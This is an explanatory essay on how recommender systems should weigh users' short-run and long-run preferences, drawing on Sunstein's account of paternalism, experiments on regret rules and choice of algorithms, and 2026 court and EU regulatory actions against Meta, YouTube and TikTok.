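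One rule permits a suggestion only if its probability of having a net utility of at least zero exceeds some threshold. The other permits it only if expected regret is below some tolerance, where regret is how much better the user's best alternative is than the suggestion. If every candidate fails, the recommender suggests nothing and the user chooses for herself.

Uğurel and Yabe tested the rules on 250 simulated travellers in an invented city over 60 days and took their results from the last day. The regret rule did best of the versions they compared in detail.

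| | Average net utility | Trips with negative net utility | Travellers worse off than with no recommender |
|---|---|---|---|
| No recommender | 0.052 | 41.5% | – |
| Standard recommender | 0.089 | 36.7% | 39.7% |
| Regret rule | 0.242 | 22.8% | 31.3% |
| Recommender that knows everyone's preferences | 0.377 | 17.6% | 27.8% |

The regret rule closed about half the gap between the standard recommender and the one with perfect knowledge of preferences, and cut the share of travellers left worse off by about a fifth. Stricter versions did less well because they also withheld good suggestions. At a threshold of 90 percent or more, the probability rule withheld all of them.

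The simulation did not fully test the central idea, because the regret rule compared each suggestion with the best of the recommender's other candidates, not with what the traveller would have done on her own. That comparison would not protect a traveller whose best alternative was dinner at a friend's house. The researchers also wrote the travellers' utilities themselves, whereas a real platform would have to infer them from feedback after each trip.

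The probability rule and the regret rule can disagree about Ruth. Suppose tonight's video is worth 5 to her and her alternative is equally likely to be sleep, worth 8, or another app, worth 1. The probability rule permits the video because its value is certain to be positive. Her regret from watching would be 3 if she would otherwise have slept and 0 if she would have opened the other app, an average of 1.5. With a tolerance of 1, the regret rule withholds the video, although recommending it would give her 5 and withholding it would give her only 4.5 on average. A designer who chooses that tolerance puts sparing her a bad night ahead of a slightly better average.

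These figures use Ruth's values at noon. At eleven at night, with a β of 0.6, she values the sleep at only 4.8. The video then beats both alternatives, so her expected regret from watching it is zero and the regret rule recommends it.

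## Who may decide what is good for a user

A designer who withholds a video because Ruth would be better off asleep is being paternalistic. Paternalism means overriding or steering a person's choices for that person's own good, so it depends on the designer's reason. A feed tuned to keep her up until one in the morning for advertising revenue may steer her far more than a bedtime reminder would, but it isn't paternalistic, because the designer isn't doing it for her sake. Limits that protect other people aren't paternalistic either. If a university shut down TikTok on campus because most students would pay for that, the students who wanted to keep it would lose out for the sake of the others.

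### Whose end is an early night?

Cass Sunstein, who co-wrote *Nudge*, distinguishes means paternalism from ends paternalism. Means paternalism helps people achieve goals they already have, much as a satellite navigation device guides a driver to the destination the driver has entered. Ends paternalism chooses the goals for them. The distinction depends on whose goal is served, not on how forceful the intervention is. Sunstein thinks that even a ban on trans fats can be means paternalism if it fits what people want for themselves. By the same reasoning, a polite reminder to go to bed is ends paternalism if the person doesn't want to sleep more.

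If the video app tells Ruth at eleven o'clock that it is time for bed, it serves her ends on some evenings but not on others.

- If she thinks it is only ten o'clock, the reminder corrects a mistake about the facts, which helps her whether she wants to sleep or to watch.
- If she never planned an early night, and the designer has merely read that adults should sleep more, the end is the designer's.
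- If she planned an early night, knows what time it is and now wants to keep watching, the reminder serves the end she had at noon and works against the one she has now.

The last case is typical of present bias. Ruth set the end "sleep more" herself, but the designer has decided that it outranks her other end. Anyone who calls the reminder "means paternalism" has therefore already adopted the long-run criterion.

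Sunstein also points out that the distinction depends on how abstractly one describes an end. If Ruth's end is a good life, almost anything a designer does to her feed can pass as a means to it, including replacing Frank's comedy clips with opera. If her end is to find out how this video finishes, any interruption frustrates it. A designer can guard against vague descriptions by using only ends that Ruth has stated herself, specifically enough that she can tell whether she has met them. "Asleep by half past eleven on work nights" would qualify, though it would still reflect what she wanted at the time of day she set it.

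### Something has to come first

Defenders of nudging reply that steering is unavoidable. Thaler and Sunstein's cafeteria director has to put some food at the front, and a recommender has to put some video at the top. People are more likely to notice what comes first, so every ranking influences what they choose. Schleef (2026), in *Consumer Choice between Recommendation Algorithms*, cites Ursu's study of the travel site Expedia, which showed some customers hotels in random order. Position affected which hotels people looked at, but once they had looked, it did not affect what they bought.

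The argument applies to every alternative ranking, so it proves that no ranking is neutral in its effects. A feed in date order favours accounts that post often and whoever posted just before Ruth opened the app. A random order favours whichever kind of video is most common, and a blank page with a search box favours things she can already name.

The need to put some video first doesn't prove that all reasons for a ranking are equally good. A teacher has to call on somebody first, but that doesn't excuse always calling on a favourite. A designer might put a video first because a user asked for it, because it suits an advertiser, or because the designer thinks it will improve her. She may reasonably accept the first reason and resent the other two. A designer can also rank by date without any view about what is good for her, so a ranking isn't paternalistic just because it affects her choices.

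The argument doesn't justify autoplay, notifications or a lock on the app. A recommender has to put items in some order, but it can do without these features, so each needs its own justification. Rankings also differ in how much they limit what a user finds. Ruth can scroll past the first video in a second, but she may never find one that the recommender has moved to position 4,000.

### A presumption in favour of the user

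In 2020 Sunstein proposed, as a working presumption for regulators, that outsiders should treat each person as the best judge of what will promote her own wellbeing, to the extent that she is adequately informed and sufficiently free of behavioural biases. The presumption applies just as well to designers. Sunstein didn't claim that people are always the best judges, and he hoped that people who disagree about what wellbeing is could still accept the presumption. For example, it leaves Helen free to read about her war without anyone having to settle whether misery in a good cause makes her life better.

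Sunstein gives two grounds for setting someone's choice aside. The first is that the conditions are not met. People often have to predict how they will like something before they have it, and they can get this wrong even when they know what they like now. The second applies even to a choice that reflects what someone ultimately wants. The choice might lead to an early death or a serious illness without giving the person nearly enough in return, on any plausible account of a good life. Sunstein wants regulators to be very cautious here, because reasonable people weigh different goods differently. A feed that worsened someone's eating disorder would probably meet the second test, but Frank's evenings wouldn't, since he is healthy and content.

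Which of Ruth's choices the presumption protects depends on what counts as a bias. Sunstein would apply the presumption by favoring active choices over passive ones, and long-run choices over those that reflect present bias. It then protects the plan she makes at noon, not her choice at night. But Bernheim would exclude her choice at night only if she had misunderstood something. The two agree about the nights when she loses track of time. On other nights, Sunstein's rule gives a definite answer because its conditions already include the long-run criterion.

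### Autonomy, error and money

Some people object to paternalism even when the paternalist is right. Bernheim argues that a person's views about her life should prevail because it is her life. The philosopher Jeremy Waldron asked in 2014 what happens to people's self-respect when others manipulate so many of their choices, even towards what may be in their interest. These objections are a good reason to make any steering visible and easy to switch off. They are a poor defence of current feeds, because exploiting Ruth's weakness for quarrels respects her no more as a chooser than steering her does. They also don't establish which choice to respect when two of Ruth's choices conflict.

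John Stuart Mill objected to outsiders overriding people's choices for their own good because outsiders know too little and rely on general presumptions, which may be wrong or may not fit the case. A recommender has far more data about a user than officials in Mill's day had about a citizen, but the data don't include how much a late evening mattered to the user. Suppose a user stays up late on 100 evenings, breaking a plan to stop earlier on 30 and staying up intentionally on the other 70. An app that detects 80 percent of the broken plans and wrongly flags 20 percent of the other evenings will interrupt the user 24 times correctly and 14 times by mistake, so more than a third of its interruptions will fall on evenings when the user meant to stay up.

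Commercial interest adds a different problem, because a company's mistakes are likely to favour the company. A platform that earns money from viewing time has a reason to choose a measure of wellbeing that rises with viewing time. Survey questions about single videos would suit it because they miss overuse. A company that does better can also lose users to its competitors. When Meta announced new limits for teenagers in *Our Agreement With Bipartisan Attorneys General* (2026), it urged TikTok and YouTube to adopt the same measures, arguing that teenagers restricted on one app simply move to another. Meta has an obvious interest in its rivals facing the same limits, but the phone experiment gives the claim some support, since adults who limited some apps also moved to others.

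### Platform, user or public

The platform can set the standard for everyone, users can choose one in advance, or the public can set limits by law. Omar, another invented user, shows why the choice matters. He is a nurse who plans to watch for 90 minutes after a late shift, does so, and is glad of it the next day. Ruth, as before, plans to watch for 30 minutes but watches for 120 if nothing stops her.

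| Arrangement | Ruth watches | Omar watches |
|---|---|---|
| No limit | 120 | 90 |
| The platform closes the app after 60 minutes | 60 | 60 |
| Users may set a limit at noon, and Ruth foresees her lapse | 30 | 90 |
| Users may set a limit at noon, and Ruth doesn't foresee it | 120 | 90 |
| The law requires a 60-minute limit that users can lift a day ahead, and Ruth doesn't foresee her lapse | 60 | 90 |

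If the standard is what Ruth and Omar plan to do, a single limit helps Ruth but hurts Omar. Letting users set their own limits is better for both, but only if Ruth knows she needs one. The last arrangement, a 60-minute limit that users can lift, relies on Ruth's naivety. She expects to stop after 30 minutes, so she sees no reason to lift it, while Omar knows he will want longer and does. Ruth may lift it too after the first night it cuts her off, but by then she will have learned something about her habits. If the standard is instead what Ruth wants at eleven at night, all of these limits are worse than none.

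A platform can adjust a standard quickly and test it on millions of people, but it has a financial stake in the result and no mandate from its users. A legislature has a mandate and can bind competing companies all at once, which neither a platform nor a single user can do. But the limits it sets are usually blunt and slow to change, and a government with power over what people see has interests of its own. Public rules can also be combined with user choice, as in the last row, where the public sets only the default for people who haven't chosen.

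Users could also choose an algorithm instead of a limit. Francis Fukuyama and co-authors popularised one such proposal, "middleware", in 2020, and the social network Bluesky already lets users subscribe to different feeds. By Sugden's opportunity criterion, the extra algorithms are a gain whether or not anyone uses them. By the other criteria, users gain only if they can tell a recommender that serves them from one that doesn't.

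Schleef tested this ability in an online experiment with 284 Americans, who chose among lotteries paying $0, $5 or $10. He first measured each person's taste for risk. Participants then made ten choices with each of two algorithms, which picked and ranked the best ten lotteries from a set of twenty. One algorithm ranked lotteries by how much that person should like them, while the other gave equal weight to that and to how little the lottery would cost an imaginary platform. Participants saw only the names "Algorithm 1" and "Algorithm 2" and had to learn from experience how they differed.

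With the second algorithm, people chose lotteries worth about $0.57 less to them per round. They noticed a difference, because they took the top lottery 21 percent of the time, compared with 45 percent under the algorithm that served their interests. Schleef then gave each person $1 to spend on changing the odds of facing either algorithm in ten more rounds. Each percentage point away from even odds cost two cents. On average, people spent a net $0.14 on the better algorithm, enough to raise its chances from 50 to 57 percent. Their payments were almost unrelated to how much they had gained from it. Their gains, together with their attitude to risk, the time they saved and the order of the algorithms, explained about 3 percent of the differences in payment.

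Schleef concludes that offering a choice of algorithms may not be enough to protect people. The result is good evidence that people misjudge how much a better algorithm is worth to them, but weaker evidence that they would pick the wrong one if choosing were free, because the prices in the experiment were too high for anyone to gain by paying. Paying $1 raised the chance of getting the better algorithm from 50% to 100%, which was worth only about $0.29, half of the $0.57 difference in value between the algorithms. A participant who understood everything and cared only about money would therefore have left the odds even, as would one who had noticed no difference between the algorithms.

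Lotteries also involve no temptation. Schleef's participants had to recognise which algorithm served a fixed set of preferences, whereas Ruth has to decide which of her preferences an algorithm should serve. Her task may be harder, because the effects of a feed can take weeks to appear. But a platform could tell her what each algorithm is for, which the participants had to work out for themselves.

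Even if the designer lets Ruth choose how long to watch, the timing of that choice favours either what she wants at noon or what she wants at night. A rule that users choose in advance favours what she wants when she is planning, however many options it offers, while a setting she can change instantly at eleven at night favours what she wants while watching. Asking her in advance is still less intrusive than deciding how long she should watch, because the designer has to defend only a view about when to ask. The designer could ask at both times and see how often the answers differ.

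People also differ in how much help they want, and many participants in the phone experiment would not have given up anything to keep their limits. However, low take-up of an option is hard to interpret. The European Union's Digital Services Act requires large platforms to offer a feed that isn't personalised, and mitk.am's *ԵՄ-ն մեղադրում է TikTok-ին «ճագարի անցքեր» ստեղծող ալգորիթմ մշակելու մեջ* (2026) quotes an official who put the share of TikTok users choosing it at 0.2 percent. The rest may prefer the personalised feed, or they may never have looked for the alternative. Few people in the phone experiment had restricted their phones beforehand, yet most of those who were offered limits kept them.

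### What a Los Angeles jury had to assume

Courts have begun to decide some of these questions. Kaley, a 20-year-old Californian (K.G.M. in court papers), sued over harm that she traced to using YouTube from age six and Instagram from age nine or eleven (reports differ). On 25 March 2026, a Los Angeles jury found that Meta and YouTube had designed and run their platforms negligently and had failed to warn users adequately. The jurors were not unanimous, according to CBS News' *Meta and YouTube found liable on all charges*. They awarded her $3 million in compensation and $3 million in punitive damages, and held Meta responsible for 70 percent.

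The jury needed very little theory of wellbeing to reach this verdict. Kaley's complaints included depression and suicidal thoughts, which are bad for a person on every theory philosophers have proposed. Nobody had to work out how long she should have spent on Instagram or which of her choices showed what she wanted. According to Hindustan Times' *Jury finds Meta and Google liable in social media addiction trial*, Meta blamed her turbulent home life, but her lawyers had to show only that the companies' negligence was a "substantial factor" in her harm, not that the platforms were its only cause.

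The two findings against the companies rest on different assumptions about users. A duty to warn is based on the idea that people can use information to protect themselves, which fits Sunstein's presumption, while a duty to design carefully is based on the idea that a company is responsible for what users predictably do, even when each user chose to keep scrolling.

The verdict is less informative about ranking. American law shields platforms from liability for what other people post, so Kaley's lawyers concentrated on endless feeds, autoplay and notifications, and jurors had to disregard the content she saw. Thubron, in *Jury reaches verdict in social media addiction trial*, lists recommendation algorithms among the features her side compared to a defective product. But an endless feed would keep few people up at night if its videos were dull, and selecting them is all a recommender does,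 so it is hard to judge one while ignoring what it recommended.

The trial judge, Carolyn Kuhl, refused in June to overturn the verdict or order a new trial. Meta appealed in July (Los Angeles Times, *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame*, 2026), and YouTube appealed within days (ABC News, *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction*, 2026). The next test cases in Los Angeles ended in settlements or withdrawals, most recently on 2 November, when Snap settled with two teenagers (CNA, *Snap settles with two teens during trial*). K.G.M. therefore remains the only verdict in that series, and a higher court may still reverse it.

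### Autopilot and rabbit holes

Under the Digital Services Act, the European Commission asks whether a large platform has assessed and reduced the risks it creates, and doesn't have to prove harm to a particular person. On 6 February 2026 it issued a preliminary finding that TikTok's design broke the Act. It objected to features such as infinite scroll, which it thought could put people into "autopilot mode" (quoted in Stokel-Walker, 2026, *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk*). Someone on autopilot keeps watching without deciding to, so this finding, like Kleinberg and colleagues' model, conflicts with the assumption that choice shows preference. The Commission reached a similar preliminary conclusion about Instagram and Facebook in July.

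In November the European Commission took the preliminary view that the recommender behind TikTok's main feed can lead people down "rabbit holes", because the more they engage with videos about sadness or body image, the more such videos it shows them. ČT24's *TikTok porušuje nařízení a vede uživatele do „králičích nor“, míní EK* reports that the Commission found the "not interested" button too weak, since viewing time could outweigh it. The Commission wants TikTok to give more weight to what users explicitly ask for and to stop using viewing time as a criterion.

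In the ranking formula at the start, the filmed quarrel narrowly beat the cooking lesson. Without the term for viewing time, the lesson comes first, with a score of 0.36 against −1.16 for the quarrel. Removing the term would also lower the ranking of a long documentary that people watch to the end because it is good.

The Commission favors what users say over what they do, which is itself a normative assumption. But people press "not interested" while scrolling, so the Commission is not favoring plans they made in advance. The change would therefore do more for people whose videos upset them than for people like Ruth, who enjoy the videos that tempt them.

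None of these findings is final. TikTok called the February one "categorically false" and the November one fundamentally inaccurate. It may now examine the evidence and reply. A final decision could bring a fine of up to 6 percent of worldwide annual turnover, but by November the Commission had not fined TikTok under any of its five sets of findings. In September, a Commission spokesperson said that nobody had offered anything satisfactory enough to close the case against Meta (Eunews, 2026).

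### Why children are different

The American states that sued Meta in 2023 alleged that its features exploited young users' limited ability to regulate themselves, as The Roanoke Star's *Miyares Joins 41 Attorney's General in Legal Action Against Meta* (2023) records. If that is true, children fail the conditions of Sunstein's presumption more often than adults do. The autonomy objection is also weaker for children, because adults already decide when a child goes to bed, and few people think this insults the child. Ruth in January could judge a year of short videos against her settled tastes, but a child's tastes are still forming, and a nine-year-old may have no earlier standard to return to.

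A designer isn't necessarily the right person to decide what is good for a user, and the settlement Meta reached with the states in August 2026 gives much of that decision to parents. NPR's *Meta, states agree to $17 billion settlement in child safety trial* (2026) describes a default limit of two hours a day for under-18s and a block from midnight to 6 a.m., which only a parent can lift. Meta denied the states' allegations. Khaleej Times' *Meta to impose 2-hour daily limit, block teen Instagram, Facebook night use* (2026) adds that the terms needed a judge's approval, and that the limit would fall to an hour per app if rival platforms made equivalent commitments. That condition addresses the problem of teenagers moving to another app, which a parent who controls only one child's phone can't solve alone.

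A two-hour limit is a public judgement about how much is too much, and it is generous enough to allow Ruth's 120 minutes. It treats a 13-year-old and a 17-year-old alike, although the older one may be better at keeping to a plan than many adults. Parents can adjust the limit, but they can also misjudge a child or lift every restriction to end an argument.

Limits for children also affect adults, because a platform has to determine who is a child. The settlement allows Meta's age checks to misclassify up to 3 percent of 13- to 15-year-olds and 10 percent of 16- and 17-year-olds as adults. If the owner of a new account hasn't verified their age within 14 days, Meta treats the account as a teenager's. An adult who would rather not prove her age would therefore also get the midnight block, and she would have no parent to lift it.
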